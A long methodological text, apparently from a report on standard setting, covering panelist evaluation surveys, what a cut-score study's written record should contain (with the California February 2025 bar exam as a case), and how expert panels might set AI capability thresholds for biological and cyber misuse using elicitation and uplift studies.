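The disagreement exposed a problem with the scoring. The total included questions about context, such as whether the patient had needed a procedure to widen the oesophagus, so the team decided to score only the frequency and severity of symptoms and their interference with daily life. In-person panels could use the same check to see whether their item ratings add up to decisions they would defend.

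Peabody's doctors rated the items online whenever they liked over 18 days and never met as a panel to discuss their ratings. This meant that nobody could dominate a discussion, but also that no facilitator was watching when someone typed 7 instead of 70. Organisers of such a study could set the software to lock the first real item until a facilitator has checked the panelist's completed practice ratings.

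## Asking panelists whether the process worked

An evaluation survey asks panelists whether they understood the task and trust the result. Katz describes it as common practice to survey panelists twice, once after training and once after their final recommendation. Organisers often cite the answers as evidence for the cut score. Because the answers are usually favourable, it matters how strongly a favourable answer supports the cut score.

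### What the surveys ask

Cizek and colleagues place the first survey after the orientation, the training and, where organisers include it, a session in which panelists take the test themselves. The survey checks whether panelists understand the main ideas and expect to be able to apply the method. Cizek and colleagues also offer a sample form for the end of the meeting, with fourteen agree-or-disagree statements and a space for comments. The table groups the statements by what they test.

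| What the statements test | What panelists agree or disagree with | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The orientation made the purpose clear; the leaders explained the task clearly; training and practice helped; taking the test helped; the performance level descriptions were clear and useful; group discussions made the process easier to understand; the panelist could follow the instructions and fill in the rating sheets accurately | 7 |
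| Usefulness of feedback | The discussion after the first round, the discussion after the second round, and the figures on students' scores were helpful | 3 |
| Time | There was enough time for discussion | 1 |
| Freedom to speak | Everyone in the group had an equal opportunity to contribute | 1 |
| Confidence in the result | The final cut scores are defensible and appropriate | 1 |
| Working conditions | The facilities and food helped people work | 1 |

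Half the statements ask panelists to judge their own understanding. An accountant who wrongly believed the pass mark had to be 75 percent could honestly agree with all seven.

The single statement about the result combines two claims. A panelist might find a cut score easy to defend because the panel followed its plan, but still think it is too low. The statement about freedom to speak covers only whether panelists had the chance, so it could miss someone who kept quiet because a former boss was in the room. The statement about time covers discussion but not rating, so a panelist who had to rush through the last 40 items could mention it only in the comments.

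*Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process* (Hambleton, 1999) includes a longer form for panels that sort students' science booklets into four categories. Panelists say whether the time for training, first classifications and discussion was too short, too long or about right. They rate their confidence in each category separately, so they can report trusting their "basic" classifications but not their "advanced" ones. They also rate how much various factors influenced them, including other panelists' first classifications. If most panelists marked that influence as very important, a reviewer would have reason to suspect conformity.

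One open-ended question on this form is how panelists took the multiple-choice items into account. This is useful because, as Hambleton notes, panelists who sort booklets made up mostly of such items may count the correct answers instead of judging the quality of the work. Asking about a known problem is likely to reveal more than asking whether the training worked.

### What an answer can change

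Organisers can still act on the first survey because no ratings count yet. If four of 15 panelists say they do not understand who the borderline examinee is, the facilitator can explain again, run another practice round and repeat the question. This works only if someone reads the forms before rating starts.

Problems found at the end of the meeting are expensive to fix because they can require a second meeting. Hambleton recalls that the organisers of the first NAEP standard setting misjudged how long the steps would take and had to bring 60 panelists back from around the country. Doubts among NAEP's grade 8 science panelists also led to a second meeting. An agency that cannot afford another meeting can only report the panelists' unfavourable answers or leave some ratings out.

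Organisers who might exclude a panelist's ratings need to set a rule for doing so before the meeting. In the display from Pitoniak's thesis, eight panelists set cut scores that averaged 33. If the panelist who chose 31 wrote at the end that they never understood the rating task, excluding them would raise the average to 33.3, which rounds up to 34. Organisers who decide what to do after seeing these figures are in effect choosing between 33 and 34, and could give a good reason for either.

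One possible rule is to exclude any panelist who reports not understanding the task, and to publish the cut score both with and without that person. However, panelists may not answer frankly if they know that doing so will get two days of their work discarded. Organisers should never exclude people for lacking confidence in the result, because that would remove the dissenters and make the rest of the panel look unanimous.

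Surveys between rounds avoid part of this problem. The *Feedback questionnaire* from a study with two rating methods has 11 questions for judges after the first day's lectures, seven after they review their first-round ratings and eight after the second round. At the first review, judges describe "any reservations or doubts" about their ratings, while the panel can still discuss those doubts and change its ratings.

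### What panels have answered

In *Standard setting for a novel esophageal conduit questionnaire*, Lee, Yost and colleagues (2018) set cut scores for a questionnaire that patients answer after surgeons have rebuilt their oesophagus. For each group of symptoms, two cut scores separate good, moderate and poor results. The 16 panelists were doctors, nurses and physician assistants with an average of 16 years' experience with such patients. For yes/no questions about symptoms, they estimated what percentage of borderline patients would answer yes.

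After the first round of ratings, 15 panelists (94 percent) said they understood the purpose of the study, and the same number said they understood the idea of a borderline patient. Thirteen (81 percent) said the training had given them the information they needed. But three (19 percent) mentioned that it was difficult to come up with the percentages. This difficulty deserves the most attention because the panelists' percentages went directly into the cut scores. The survey came too late to help anyone prepare for the first round, but panelists could still revise their ratings in a second round.

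Responses to the final survey were more mixed. Everyone who answered understood the purpose and found the training sufficient. However, 18 percent disagreed that the process would produce fair cut scores, 27 percent would not have been comfortable defending it to their peers, and 27 percent thought the descriptions of good, moderate and poor results were inaccurate. Nearly half did not find it useful to practise with real items.

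These percentages all correspond to elevenths, so it seems that only 11 of the 16 panelists answered and that the 27 percent were three people. The figure for the whole panel would then be between 19 percent, if none of the other five shared their discomfort, and 50 percent, if all five did. The missing answers might also explain why approval of the training rose from 81 to 100 percent, since the people who had found it insufficient may not have filled in the second form.

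Some panelists who disagreed explained that they found it hard to tell at that stage how useful the cut scores would be, and they again mentioned the percentages. Panelists also pointed out that some descriptions were circular, such as describing a patient with a good score as "good". Lee and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, and ten of the panelists met again to rate nine items, most of them new. This was a sensible response to late criticism, but the final cut scores still included ratings that panelists had made with the old descriptions. The organisers did not survey the panel after the follow-up meeting.

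Two Korean studies used five-point scales. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, had 16 nursing professors set cut scores for two practice versions of the national nursing examination. In a final survey, their ratings averaged 4.56 for understanding the training and 4.69 for the clarity of the definition of a minimally competent nurse. Nobody reported difficulty estimating how such a nurse would do on each item. Confidence averaged 4.44 for the first cut score and 4.56 for the one the entire panel produced.

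Judging by their ratings, the panelists probably found the task harder at the start. In the first round on the first examination, their estimates for 36 of the 295 items had a standard deviation of more than 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On the second examination, only three items had such a wide spread. The panelists had evidently learned to agree, but a single survey at the end could not measure how well they had understood the task when they began.

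The panel's cut scores for the practice versions were 74.4 and 76.8 out of 100, while the existing pass mark for the real examination is 60. The practice versions may be easier or harder than the real examination, so the gap does not prove that the panel's cut scores or the existing pass mark are wrong. The panel's high confidence does not help show which standard is right, because the professors were not choosing between 60 and 75 when they expressed it.

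In Park, Yim and colleagues (2020), *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, the answers of 15 medical professors varied more from question to question. On average, they rated their understanding of the orientation 4.6, but rated the ease of estimating a minimally competent doctor's chance of answering correctly only 3.1. People can evidently follow an explanation of the task and still find the task hard, which a survey about the orientation alone would not have shown.

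Park and colleagues also asked panelists three times whether a panel could set the cut score by rating only part of the examination. Support was 71 percent before the first workshop, 40 percent right after the second, and 50 percent once the panel had seen the overall results. Panelists' opinions of a procedure can depend a good deal on when someone asks.

### From confident panelists to a sound cut score

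Panelists know things about a meeting that no observer can see, such as whether they felt rushed or gave up trying to picture the borderline examinee. If most panelists say they do not trust the result, an adopting body should hesitate to use it. Panelists' confidence is much weaker evidence that the cut score is sound.

When nearly every panel reports high confidence, that confidence does little to distinguish good panels from bad ones, but a lack of high confidence is still informative. Suppose that half of all panels work well and half work badly, and that 95 percent of the good panels and 85 percent of the bad ones report high confidence. Among panels that report high confidence, the share that worked well is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent for all panels. Among the other panels, the share is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25 percent.

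One reason a bad panel might report high confidence is politeness. Panelists have usually spent a day or more with the facilitator, who may also hand out the form, and criticism can feel ungrateful. Even so, several of the oesophageal panelists criticised their meeting.

Another reason is pride, because panelists who rate the cut score are judging their own work. Park's professors gave an average of 3.6 for the suitability of their individual ratings and 4.1 for the final cut score calculated from them. The higher figure can be reasonable, because averaging cancels out some individual mistakes, but it does not cancel mistakes that the panelists share. The same panel used three methods on the 2017 examination and got cut scores of 61.9, 63.5 and 66.4 percent. The highest and lowest are about 16 questions apart on a 360-question test, and a rating of 4.1 for "the final cut score" does not show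 which of the three deserves that confidence.

Panelists also seem to grow more confident as they get used to the task. In *Examining Panelist Data from a Bilingual Standard Setting Study*, Rodeck, Chin and colleagues analysed surveys from 39 educators, 20 working in English and 19 in French, who set cut scores for a ninth-grade mathematics test. Over three rounds, average confidence rose from about 2.7 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, while the cut score the researchers studied did not change significantly.

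Closer agreement could explain some of the rise in confidence between the first and second rounds, but not the later rise. Between the second and third rounds, the English group's confidence rose from 3.10 to 3.65, while the standard deviation of its cut scores barely changed, from 1.88 to 1.92. Before the third round, panelists had learned how many students would fall into each category, which may have given them good reason to be more confident. Because they rated their confidence in all three rounds at the end, the rise may also partly reflect how they remembered the meeting.

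Panelists' comfort with giving ratings was no easier to interpret. Those who had been more comfortable in the first round changed their cut scores less in the second if they were in the English group, but more if they were in the French group.

A panel's confidence can prevent it from correcting a mistake. Hambleton reports that panelists who have worked for two or three days often find it very hard to revise their cut scores when they see impact data, because they trust the process and feel that a change would be "playing with the numbers". This resistance keeps panelists who followed a sound process from adjusting their cut scores to reach a familiar pass rate, but it also keeps panelists who misunderstood the task from taking a surprising pass rate as a sign that something went wrong.

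*Using an Extended Angoff Procedure to Set Standards on Complex Performance Assessments* (Hambleton and Plake, 1995) provides the clearest case of panelists whose confidence did not extend to the whole standard. The panelists estimated the scores that barely certifiable candidates would earn on several practical exercises, and chose weights for the exercises. They found the procedure straightforward, agreed closely and had high confidence in the resulting standards. But the procedure was fully compensatory, so a strong result on one exercise could make up for a weak result on another. When offered a choice, the panelists definitely preferred a rule that was at least partly conjunctive, under which candidates must also reach a minimum on particular parts.

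Suppose a test has three exercises, each worth four points, and the cut score on the total is 9. A candidate with scores of 3, 3 and 3 passes, and so does one with 4, 4 and 1. A panelist who thinks nobody should pass with a 1 on any exercise would want to fail the second candidate, but any cut score on the total that fails the second candidate also fails the first.

The two answers are consistent, because panelists can be confident that 9 is the right total under the rule they were given and still think the rule is wrong. A question about confidence in the cut score covers only the choices panelists have in mind, which may not include the scoring rule unless someone asks about it.

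### Getting more from the answers

Organisers can include questions with right answers in both surveys, as they would in a readiness check. Baron, Sireci and Slater (2020), in *Evaluating Panelists' Understanding of Standard Setting Data*, surveyed eight panels of teachers who used the Bookmark method. Many understood the data they saw, but others did not, and some drew conclusions that the statistics on the panel's own judgments could not support. Baron and colleagues concluded that organisers need to evaluate this understanding. For example, organisers could show panelists a median bookmark on page 22 and ask whether it describes the students' results or the panel's opinions.

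Organisers can test whether panelists accept the rule behind the cut score by asking about particular cases. They could describe one candidate with scores of 3, 3 and 3 and another with 4, 4 and 1, ask who should pass, and compare the answers with the results under the cut score. The question has no right answer, but if most panelists would fail someone who passes under the rule, the adopting body should know.

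Graded scales let panelists express mild doubts. Cizek and colleagues suggest replacing the two boxes on their form with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), which also lets organisers calculate averages. But averages can hide disagreement. In the final oesophageal survey, the statements that the cut scores would be fair and that the panelist would defend the process both averaged 2.9, although apparently two people disagreed with the first and three with the second. It is better to publish the number of people who chose each answer.

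Anonymity makes criticism easier, and Hambleton's form tells panelists not to write their names. But if the forms have no identification, nobody can compare a panelist's doubts with that panelist's ratings. Rodeck and colleagues solve this by having panelists choose an identification number and use it on both the form and the ratings. On a small panel, comments may still reveal who wrote them. The oesophageal panel had only one clinical nurse specialist, for example, so a remark about nursing would not have been hard to trace. Someone other than the facilitator should collect the forms.

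Cizek and colleagues generally avoid open questions that need long answers, because tired panelists may not return the form. Hambleton's form ends with four such questions. One short open question about the panelist's greatest doubt seems a fair compromise, because comments can explain why a panelist disagreed, which a tick can't.

Organisers should report every dissenting answer and how many panelists returned the form. Rodeck and colleagues note that organisers usually examine survey data only for negative comments that could threaten the validity of the process. That is a reasonable start, provided they also publish those comments. Lee and colleagues published the full results of their final survey, so readers can see its weaknesses, but they left the panelists' doubts out of their abstract.

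Identification numbers would make the dissenting answers more useful by linking them to each panelist's cut score. Suppose three members of a panel that recommends a cut score of 33 say they would not defend the process. If their own cut scores were 36, 37 and 37, they may mainly think the standard is too low. If their cut scores were 31, 33 and 35, their objection is more likely to concern how the panel worked, and the organisers should find out what went wrong before they send the recommendation to the adopting body.

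## What the written record must contain

A testing programme may have to defend a cut score years after the meeting that produced it, when nobody remembers exactly what happened. Zieky and Perie advise organisers to write the record as though someone will have to "reconstruct and defend" every part of the study. Morgan reports that many institutions, when asked where a placement cut score came from, either cannot explain or say they copied it from another college.

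### What published requirements ask for

Perie (2008), in *TAC Requirements for Standard Setting Plans and Reports Submitted for K–12 Assessments*, gives an especially detailed list. The document, from the Center for Assessment, tells testing companies what a state's technical advisory committee (a group of outside measurement experts) expects to see. Companies submit a plan before the meeting and a report afterwards. The report starts from the plan and adds what happened, including:

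- the cut scores and their spread after every round
- the pass-rate charts, preferably exactly as panelists saw them
- the reasons for any gap between the intended and actual panel, and how the gap might affect the result
- every answer to the survey's open questions, matched where possible to the low rating it explains.

Perie says companies may copy some sections of the plan, including the one on materials, straight into the report. This is risky because a copied section describes what the organisers intended, which may differ from what they did. Cizek (2019), in *Observation and Report on North Carolina End-of Grade (3-8), End-of-Course*, describes a workshop at which the organisers added a column of item statistics to some rating sheets partway through. A materials section copied from the plan would have left out this change.

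Other lists are shorter. Zieky and Perie's has nine items, including the ratings at every stage and the reasons for any change that policymakers make. Under the Buros Center for Testing's *Standards for Accreditation of Testing Programs* (2017), a programme should document its method, the recommended cut score and how much panelists varied, and should report the cut score it adopts. It does not have to explain any difference between the two scores. *Integrating Policymakers into the Standard Setting Process* (Foley and Owens, 2020) quotes a stricter rule from ICE, which sets standards for certification programmes, that organisations must keep the study's result, the standard they applied and their reasons for any difference.

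WestEd's *Framework for Collecting Evidence for Test Validation* has a single row on standard setting. Besides defensible cut scores, the row lists only the methods or experts used, the standard error of measurement and the number of participants. An outsider could not check a cut score from those facts alone.

The following table combines the fuller lists with the checks that earlier sections recommended.

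| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision the cut score will serve, the people it affects and the performance standard |
| Plan | The full plan with its date, any later versions and who approved them |
| Panel | Recruitment targets and methods, numbers invited and attending, qualifications, declared interests and reasons for any shortfall |
| Training | Slides, scripts, practice items, the exact wording of the rating task and the results of readiness checks |
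| Agenda | Planned and actual times |
| Ratings | Every rating by panelist, item and round |
| Data shown | A copy of each display, the group of examinees it describes and when panelists saw it |
| Calculations | Formula, exclusions, rounding and any conversion between scales |
| Survey | The number of forms returned, the count for each answer and all comments |
| Departures from the plan | What changed, when and why, who decided, and whether they had seen ratings or pass rates |
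| Recommendation | The panel's cut score, its standard error and the resulting pass rate |
| Adoption | The final cut score, the information the adopting body saw and its reasons |

Organisers do not have to publish all of this in one document. Morgan separates the technical report from an archive of completed forms and spreadsheets. Organisers can protect panelists and secret test questions by using code numbers and leaving out the questions' text. The number of ratings is manageable, since 15 panelists who rate 100 questions twice produce only 3,000.

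### Could another team repeat the study?

ETS, the testing organisation that published Zieky and Perie's primer, requires the record to give enough detail for knowledgeable people to "evaluate and replicate the study". The method's name is rarely enough for that. The North Carolina workshop, which set cut scores for school mathematics tests, used the Bookmark method with a 50 percent chance of success instead of the more usual two-thirds. A team told only the method's name would probably use two-thirds, and in the earlier example that choice moved the cut score by nearly five points.

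Organisers also need to describe small activities accurately. In North Carolina, panelists were supposed to take a version of the test, but the organisers dropped this step in the groups using the Bookmark method because many teachers had probably seen the test already. Panelists in those groups instead tried a few questions from the Bookmark booklet. Cizek thought it was unclear whether this gave them the same sense of the test's difficulty as taking the test would have. If the organisers reported only that panelists "became familiar with the test", another team would not know which activity to repeat.

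The record must describe the steps the panel followed. Without that description, readers can't tell whether a difference between two panels' cut scores came from the panelists or the procedure. Panels can recommend different cut scores even when they follow the same steps, as Pitoniak's two panels of accountants did.

### Could a critic recompute the cut score?

A critic needs the individual ratings and every rule for combining them. If a report gives only the highest, lowest and median cut scores, nobody can recalculate the mean or see how the result would change without a particular panelist.

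California's February 2025 bar examination shows how useful the details can be. It used new multiple-choice questions, so the state needed a new passing score. In a petition to the state's Supreme Court, the State Bar of California (2025) explained how it arrived at one. A panel concluded that a minimally competent lawyer should answer 133 of 175 questions correctly. The State Bar then dropped four questions because of doubts about their accuracy and lowered the panel's figure by four, to 129 out of 171.

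The panel expected such a lawyer to answer 76 percent of the questions correctly. At that rate, dropping four questions should remove about three correct answers and leave a figure of 130. The panel may have thought these four questions were easier than most, or rounding may explain the difference. A critic who had the panel's ratings for the four questions could quickly check these explanations.

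A later step in the calculation matters more. The committee that oversees the examination lowered a proposed score of 120 to 114, a reduction that the petition describes as two standard errors of measurement. One standard error would therefore be 3 points. The usual formula is

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability).

With the petition's reliability of 0.89, a standard error of 3 points implies a standard deviation of about 9 points, which seems low for a test of 171 questions. If the standard deviation were 15, the standard error would be about 5 points and the same rule would give a score of 110. The candidates' score distribution would show whether 3 points was right.

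### Could a reader see every point of discretion?

People running a study often have to make choices that the plan leaves open. The record should show who made each choice, what the alternatives were and what that person already knew about the results.

The California petition does fairly well on this test. The State Bar left 29 of the 200 questions out of the scoring, and the petition separates them by the reason for removal:

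- Seventeen went because candidates who did badly overall were more likely to answer them correctly than candidates who did well. This was close to an automatic rule.
- Eight went after the State Bar's measurement specialist, Chad Buckendahl, and his team weighed several statistics. This required judgement, because the target ranges for those statistics were goals and not strict limits.
- Four went because a subject expert doubted their accuracy. The expert had raised these doubts before the examination, but the State Bar told Buckendahl only after his team had selected the 175 questions to score.

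The petition also discloses that Buckendahl told the panel, as guidance, that candidates who had passed in the previous two years would typically have answered 110 to 124 questions correctly. The panel went above this range, but the guidance may still have lowered its figure. A reader who saw only the final 129 would not know to consider that possibility.

Organisers can make it easier to see where discretion was used by keeping a dated log of decisions during the study. An entry might read: "11:40, day 2. Facilitator excluded panelist 6's first-round ratings because the panelist had used a ten-point scale. Facilitator had seen the panel's average." The last sentence matters because a facilitator who had seen the average could have known how the exclusion would move the cut score.

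### What a witness or an auditor can add

The organisers' report is usually the main source for the ratings and the reasoning behind the plan. But organisers cannot report problems they failed to notice, and they may leave out embarrassing ones.

An independent observer can notice things that the ratings don't show. In North Carolina, Cizek noted that one table had 11 people, which seemed too many for close discussion. He also watched two groups adjust cut scores so that they made sense from one grade to the next. Panelists suggested the changes in one group, but in the other the facilitator suggested them and, to save time, put together a full set of adjusted scores based on what panelists had said. Recording only that "the panelists agreed on minor adjustments" in both meetings would leave out this important difference.

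Cizek also recorded why the organisers changed the plan for the state's alternate tests, which are for pupils with special needs. At the end of the second day, they saw that the recommended cut scores would classify pupils very differently from earlier years, and that many ratings did not match how pupils had done on the items. The next morning, they showed panelists the actual item results and let them revise their third-round ratings.

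Cizek considered the organisers' adjustments reasonable, and panelists found the data helpful. His account gives the order of events, so readers can ask whether anyone would have checked the ratings against the item results if the pass rates had looked familiar. But Cizek could not observe several rooms at once, and he wrote his report before the panelists' survey results were available.

An auditor compares the record with the plan the organisers fixed beforehand. Every difference needs an explanation, even if everyone in the room thought it sensible. An audit can catch missing ratings, panelists who did not meet the recruitment rules, or a formula that changed after the results came in. It will not reveal a flaw in a plan that the organisers followed, and documents are unlikely to show that a facilitator sounded impatient with a dissenter.

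Organisers can decide in advance who will certify that the process followed the approved plan. Smarter Balanced, a group of US states that share school tests, assigned this job to an independent advisory committee and an expert auditor, according to its *Achievement Level Setting Overview*.

An audit of the process should continue until the adopting body has made its decision. Slides from the California Department of Education show that the Smarter Balanced advisory committee endorsed the design and implementation of the process on October 30, 2014. The states' education leaders were due to consider the recommendations on November 6, using the standard error of measurement to limit any changes. The endorsement could not cover what they did a week later.

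Outside auditors can also review a study long afterwards if its original intentions are on record. The California State Auditor (2026) reported that problems with questions on the February 2025 bar examination had forced the State Bar to remove more of them from scoring than it had intended. According to the petition, the State Bar had planned to leave 25 questions unscored but left out 29.

### When the adopting body changes the number

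Foley and Owens point out that even a board that always adopts the panel's average has made a policy decision. A board that departs from the average has more to explain. It often gives its reasons too late for the technical report, so organisers should add them afterwards.

The California petition gives the proposals at each stage. The written part of the examination was worth 700 points.

| Proposal | Multiple choice | Written | Total |
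|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 129 | 518 | 647 |
| Buckendahl's first recommendation | 120 | 440 | 560 |
| Buckendahl's second recommendation | 117 | 430 | 547 |
| Committee | 114 | 420 | 534 |

Buckendahl set aside the panel's 518 because only 1.8 percent of candidates would have passed the written part, and chose figures that would roughly reproduce earlier pass rates. The committee recommended going lower because severe technical failures had disrupted the examination. Buckendahl had found the data too unreliable to sort candidates by how badly the failures affected them, so the reduction applied to everyone. The committee limited its recommendation to that examination. The court agreed on May 2, three days after receiving the petition, according to the State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2025 Bar Exam Results* (2025).

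These reasons are specific enough to dispute. A critic could object that candidates who had no technical trouble benefited too, or that six multiple-choice questions were too few to compensate someone whose screen kept freezing. A critic could also ask whether reproducing old pass rates breaks the rule in the professional *Standards* against adjusting a cut score to control how many people pass.

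A margin of error can limit how far a board moves a cut score, but the board still has to explain why it moved the score up or down. The State Bar of California's *Report to the Admissions and Education Committee* (2017) dealt with an earlier proposal to lower the passing score, then 1440. After public comment, staff added 1390 to the options and noted that it was within two standard errors of the panel's median. But the margin extends equally far above the median, so it would support raising the score just as well.

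Suppose a panel recommends a cut score of 33 on a 46-item licensing test and the board adopts 31. If the panel's standard error is 0.53, as in Pitoniak's display of eight panelists, 31 is nearly four standard errors below the recommendation, so the board cannot plausibly say that another panel of the same kind might have chosen it.

The board could have a different reason, and each reason calls for different evidence. If it thinks the panel misunderstood the task, it should point to the ratings or survey answers that show this, and explain why it did not ask the panel to meet again. If it thinks the performance standard is too demanding, it should rewrite the standard to match the new number. It might also accept the standard but worry that competent people will fail because of measurement error.

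To judge the last reason, readers need to see the effects of each cut score. The figures below are invented and assume 500 candidates, a standard error of measurement of 2.9 points and normally distributed errors. A candidate "at 33" would average 33 over many retakes and so exactly meets the panel's standard.

| Cut score | Candidates who pass | Chance that a candidate at 33 fails | Chance that a candidate at 30 passes |
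|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 320 | 43% | 19% |
| 32 | 352 | 30% | 30% |
| 31 | 385 | 19% | 43% |
| 30 | 410 | 11% | 57% |

The board's entry in the record might then read:

> The panel recommended a cut score of 33, and the board adopts 31 for the 2027 examinations. We accept the panel's standard, but we think failing a competent candidate does more harm than passing a slightly weaker one, because new licensees work under supervision for a year. On March 3, before the panel met, we resolved that a candidate who exactly meets the standard should have at most a one-in-five chance of failing. The highest cut score that satisfies this rule is 31. We saw the table of pass rates and errors before voting. Sixty-five more candidates will pass at 31 than at 33. Two of our nine members voted for 33 because they believe small firms supervise new staff poorly. We will review the decision in 2028.

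A critic can use the full entry to check the date of the March resolution, ask whether one in five is the right limit, and point out that a candidate at 30 now has a 43 percent chance of passing instead of 19 percent. A critic would have nothing specific to examine if the board had written only that it "considered all relevant factors and adopted 31". If the two dissenters are right about small firms, a survey of new licensees could show it before the 2028 review.

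## Who would judge an AI capability trigger, and what they would be asked

A supervisor on an accountancy panel has usually worked with many new accountants who only just deserved to pass, but nobody has comparable experience of AI models that are only just dangerous enough to require action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace rare expert talent. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. When it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

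Mythos 5 may therefore be close to a borderline case, but this is based only on the opinion of people who tested it. The contrasting-groups method can't be used because it needs known cases on both sides of the standard, and nobody has watched attackers use one model that falls just short of CB-2 and another that just exceeds it.

People already make these judgements. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous help from it. A panel would make such judgements before the model's results are available and attach them to a score.

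Panelists would predict the evaluation score at which a model would give a certain kind of user a certain amount of help with an attack. They would need to imagine the model, the user and the attack, whereas an Angoff panelist imagines only an examinee. As in licensing, an authority should first decide how much help is too much. For example, it might require extra safeguards once a model would enable ten more of every hundred biology graduates to complete the laboratory work for a known virus. The panel would then estimate the score that corresponds to this standard.

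RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support for "if-then" rules of this kind among experts at a 2025 workshop in Paris. Choosing the number that would trigger such a rule is much harder than supporting the rule.

### What happened when experts tried

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement on cyberattacks. In their scenario, criminals had tricked their way into a large US company and needed working malware. Forecasters in another study had put their chance of success without AI at 25 percent. The panel estimated how much a language model would raise that chance, given the hardest task the model could solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench ranks the puzzles by the fastest human team's solving time, and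 the organisers chose five with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

The panel met online for two hours. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and give a probability, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine took part and seven stayed to the end. Murray and colleagues then excluded two people who had misread the question, so the results for the later puzzles come from only five experts.

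The experts' published estimates give these averages after discussion:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |

Suppose a regulator wanted safeguards once the criminals' chance of success reached 40 percent. A model would reach that threshold by group A's estimates when it could solve the 42-minute puzzle. Group B's estimates would put the chance at only 30 percent even after a model had solved the 123-minute puzzle.

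Both groups had the same information but settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated while real malware is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Evidence about how criminals work with AI might resolve this disagreement, but practice at estimating probabilities would not. The study was useful for showing that this evidence is missing. Averaging the estimates of a single panel could easily have hidden the disagreement.

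Group A's averages are also inconsistent. By assumption, a model that can solve the 123-minute puzzle can also solve the 42-minute one, so the chance of success should not fall from 42 to 39 percent. One member thought the slower puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity. If so, solving time is a poor guide to difficulty, and the organisers should fix the ranking before asking for estimates.

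Discussion probably corrected at least one mistake, since one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75 to 30 percent. On the fourth puzzle, group A's estimates went from 40, 55 and 60 percent to 55, 60 and 60. As with any panel, this convergence could reflect learning or conformity.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gave experts much more time. Nine of the 43 people they approached took part, answering questions about ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made about 50 estimates alone, discussed them online and then revised them. With each best guess, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

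Extra time did not prevent mistakes. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of capability. Experts did not always express more uncertainty when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation between distance and uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.80 across the experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. This advice matters for any trigger derived from such estimates, because a trigger is an exact number.

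### A prediction that researchers could check

Nobody knows the criminals' true chance of success, so these studies cannot show whether the experts were right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that made such a check possible. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 in the AI group.

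*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of that uplift made by 77 people before the results were known. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate forecasts. The table shows median predictions, and its last column gives the second figure divided by the first.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
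|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The virologists' percentages were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because skilled people forget how hard the basics once were.

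The virologists, however, look better than the superforecasters on the ratio. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on the core tasks by about 1.3, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may have judged fairly well how much the models would help while misjudging the people who would use them. A trigger that refers to "ten more people in every hundred" requires panelists to judge both.

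Experts have also misjudged how soon models would pass a test. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, then found with the research group SecureBio that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the best team in April 2025.

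In these two studies, people expected too little of AI on a test and too much of it in the laboratory. A panel that made both errors could set the trigger too low, because experts who think a test is harder for AI than it is may credit any model that passes it with too much practical ability.

### A panel for biological misuse

For a trigger on biological misuse, two panels of ten that train and meet separately would be a reasonable start. Each could have these members:

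| Seats | Who | What they can judge | What they may get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Laboratory biologists, at least two of whom teach beginners | Where a novice would get stuck | How much a novice already knows |
| 2 | Specialists in failed attacks and weapons programmes | Which obstacles outside the laboratory stop attackers | How far cases from before AI still apply |
| 2 | AI evaluation specialists | What a test score implies about other tasks | How much harder physical work is than a test |
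| 2 | Forecasters with a scored record | How to turn mixed evidence into a probability | The biology |

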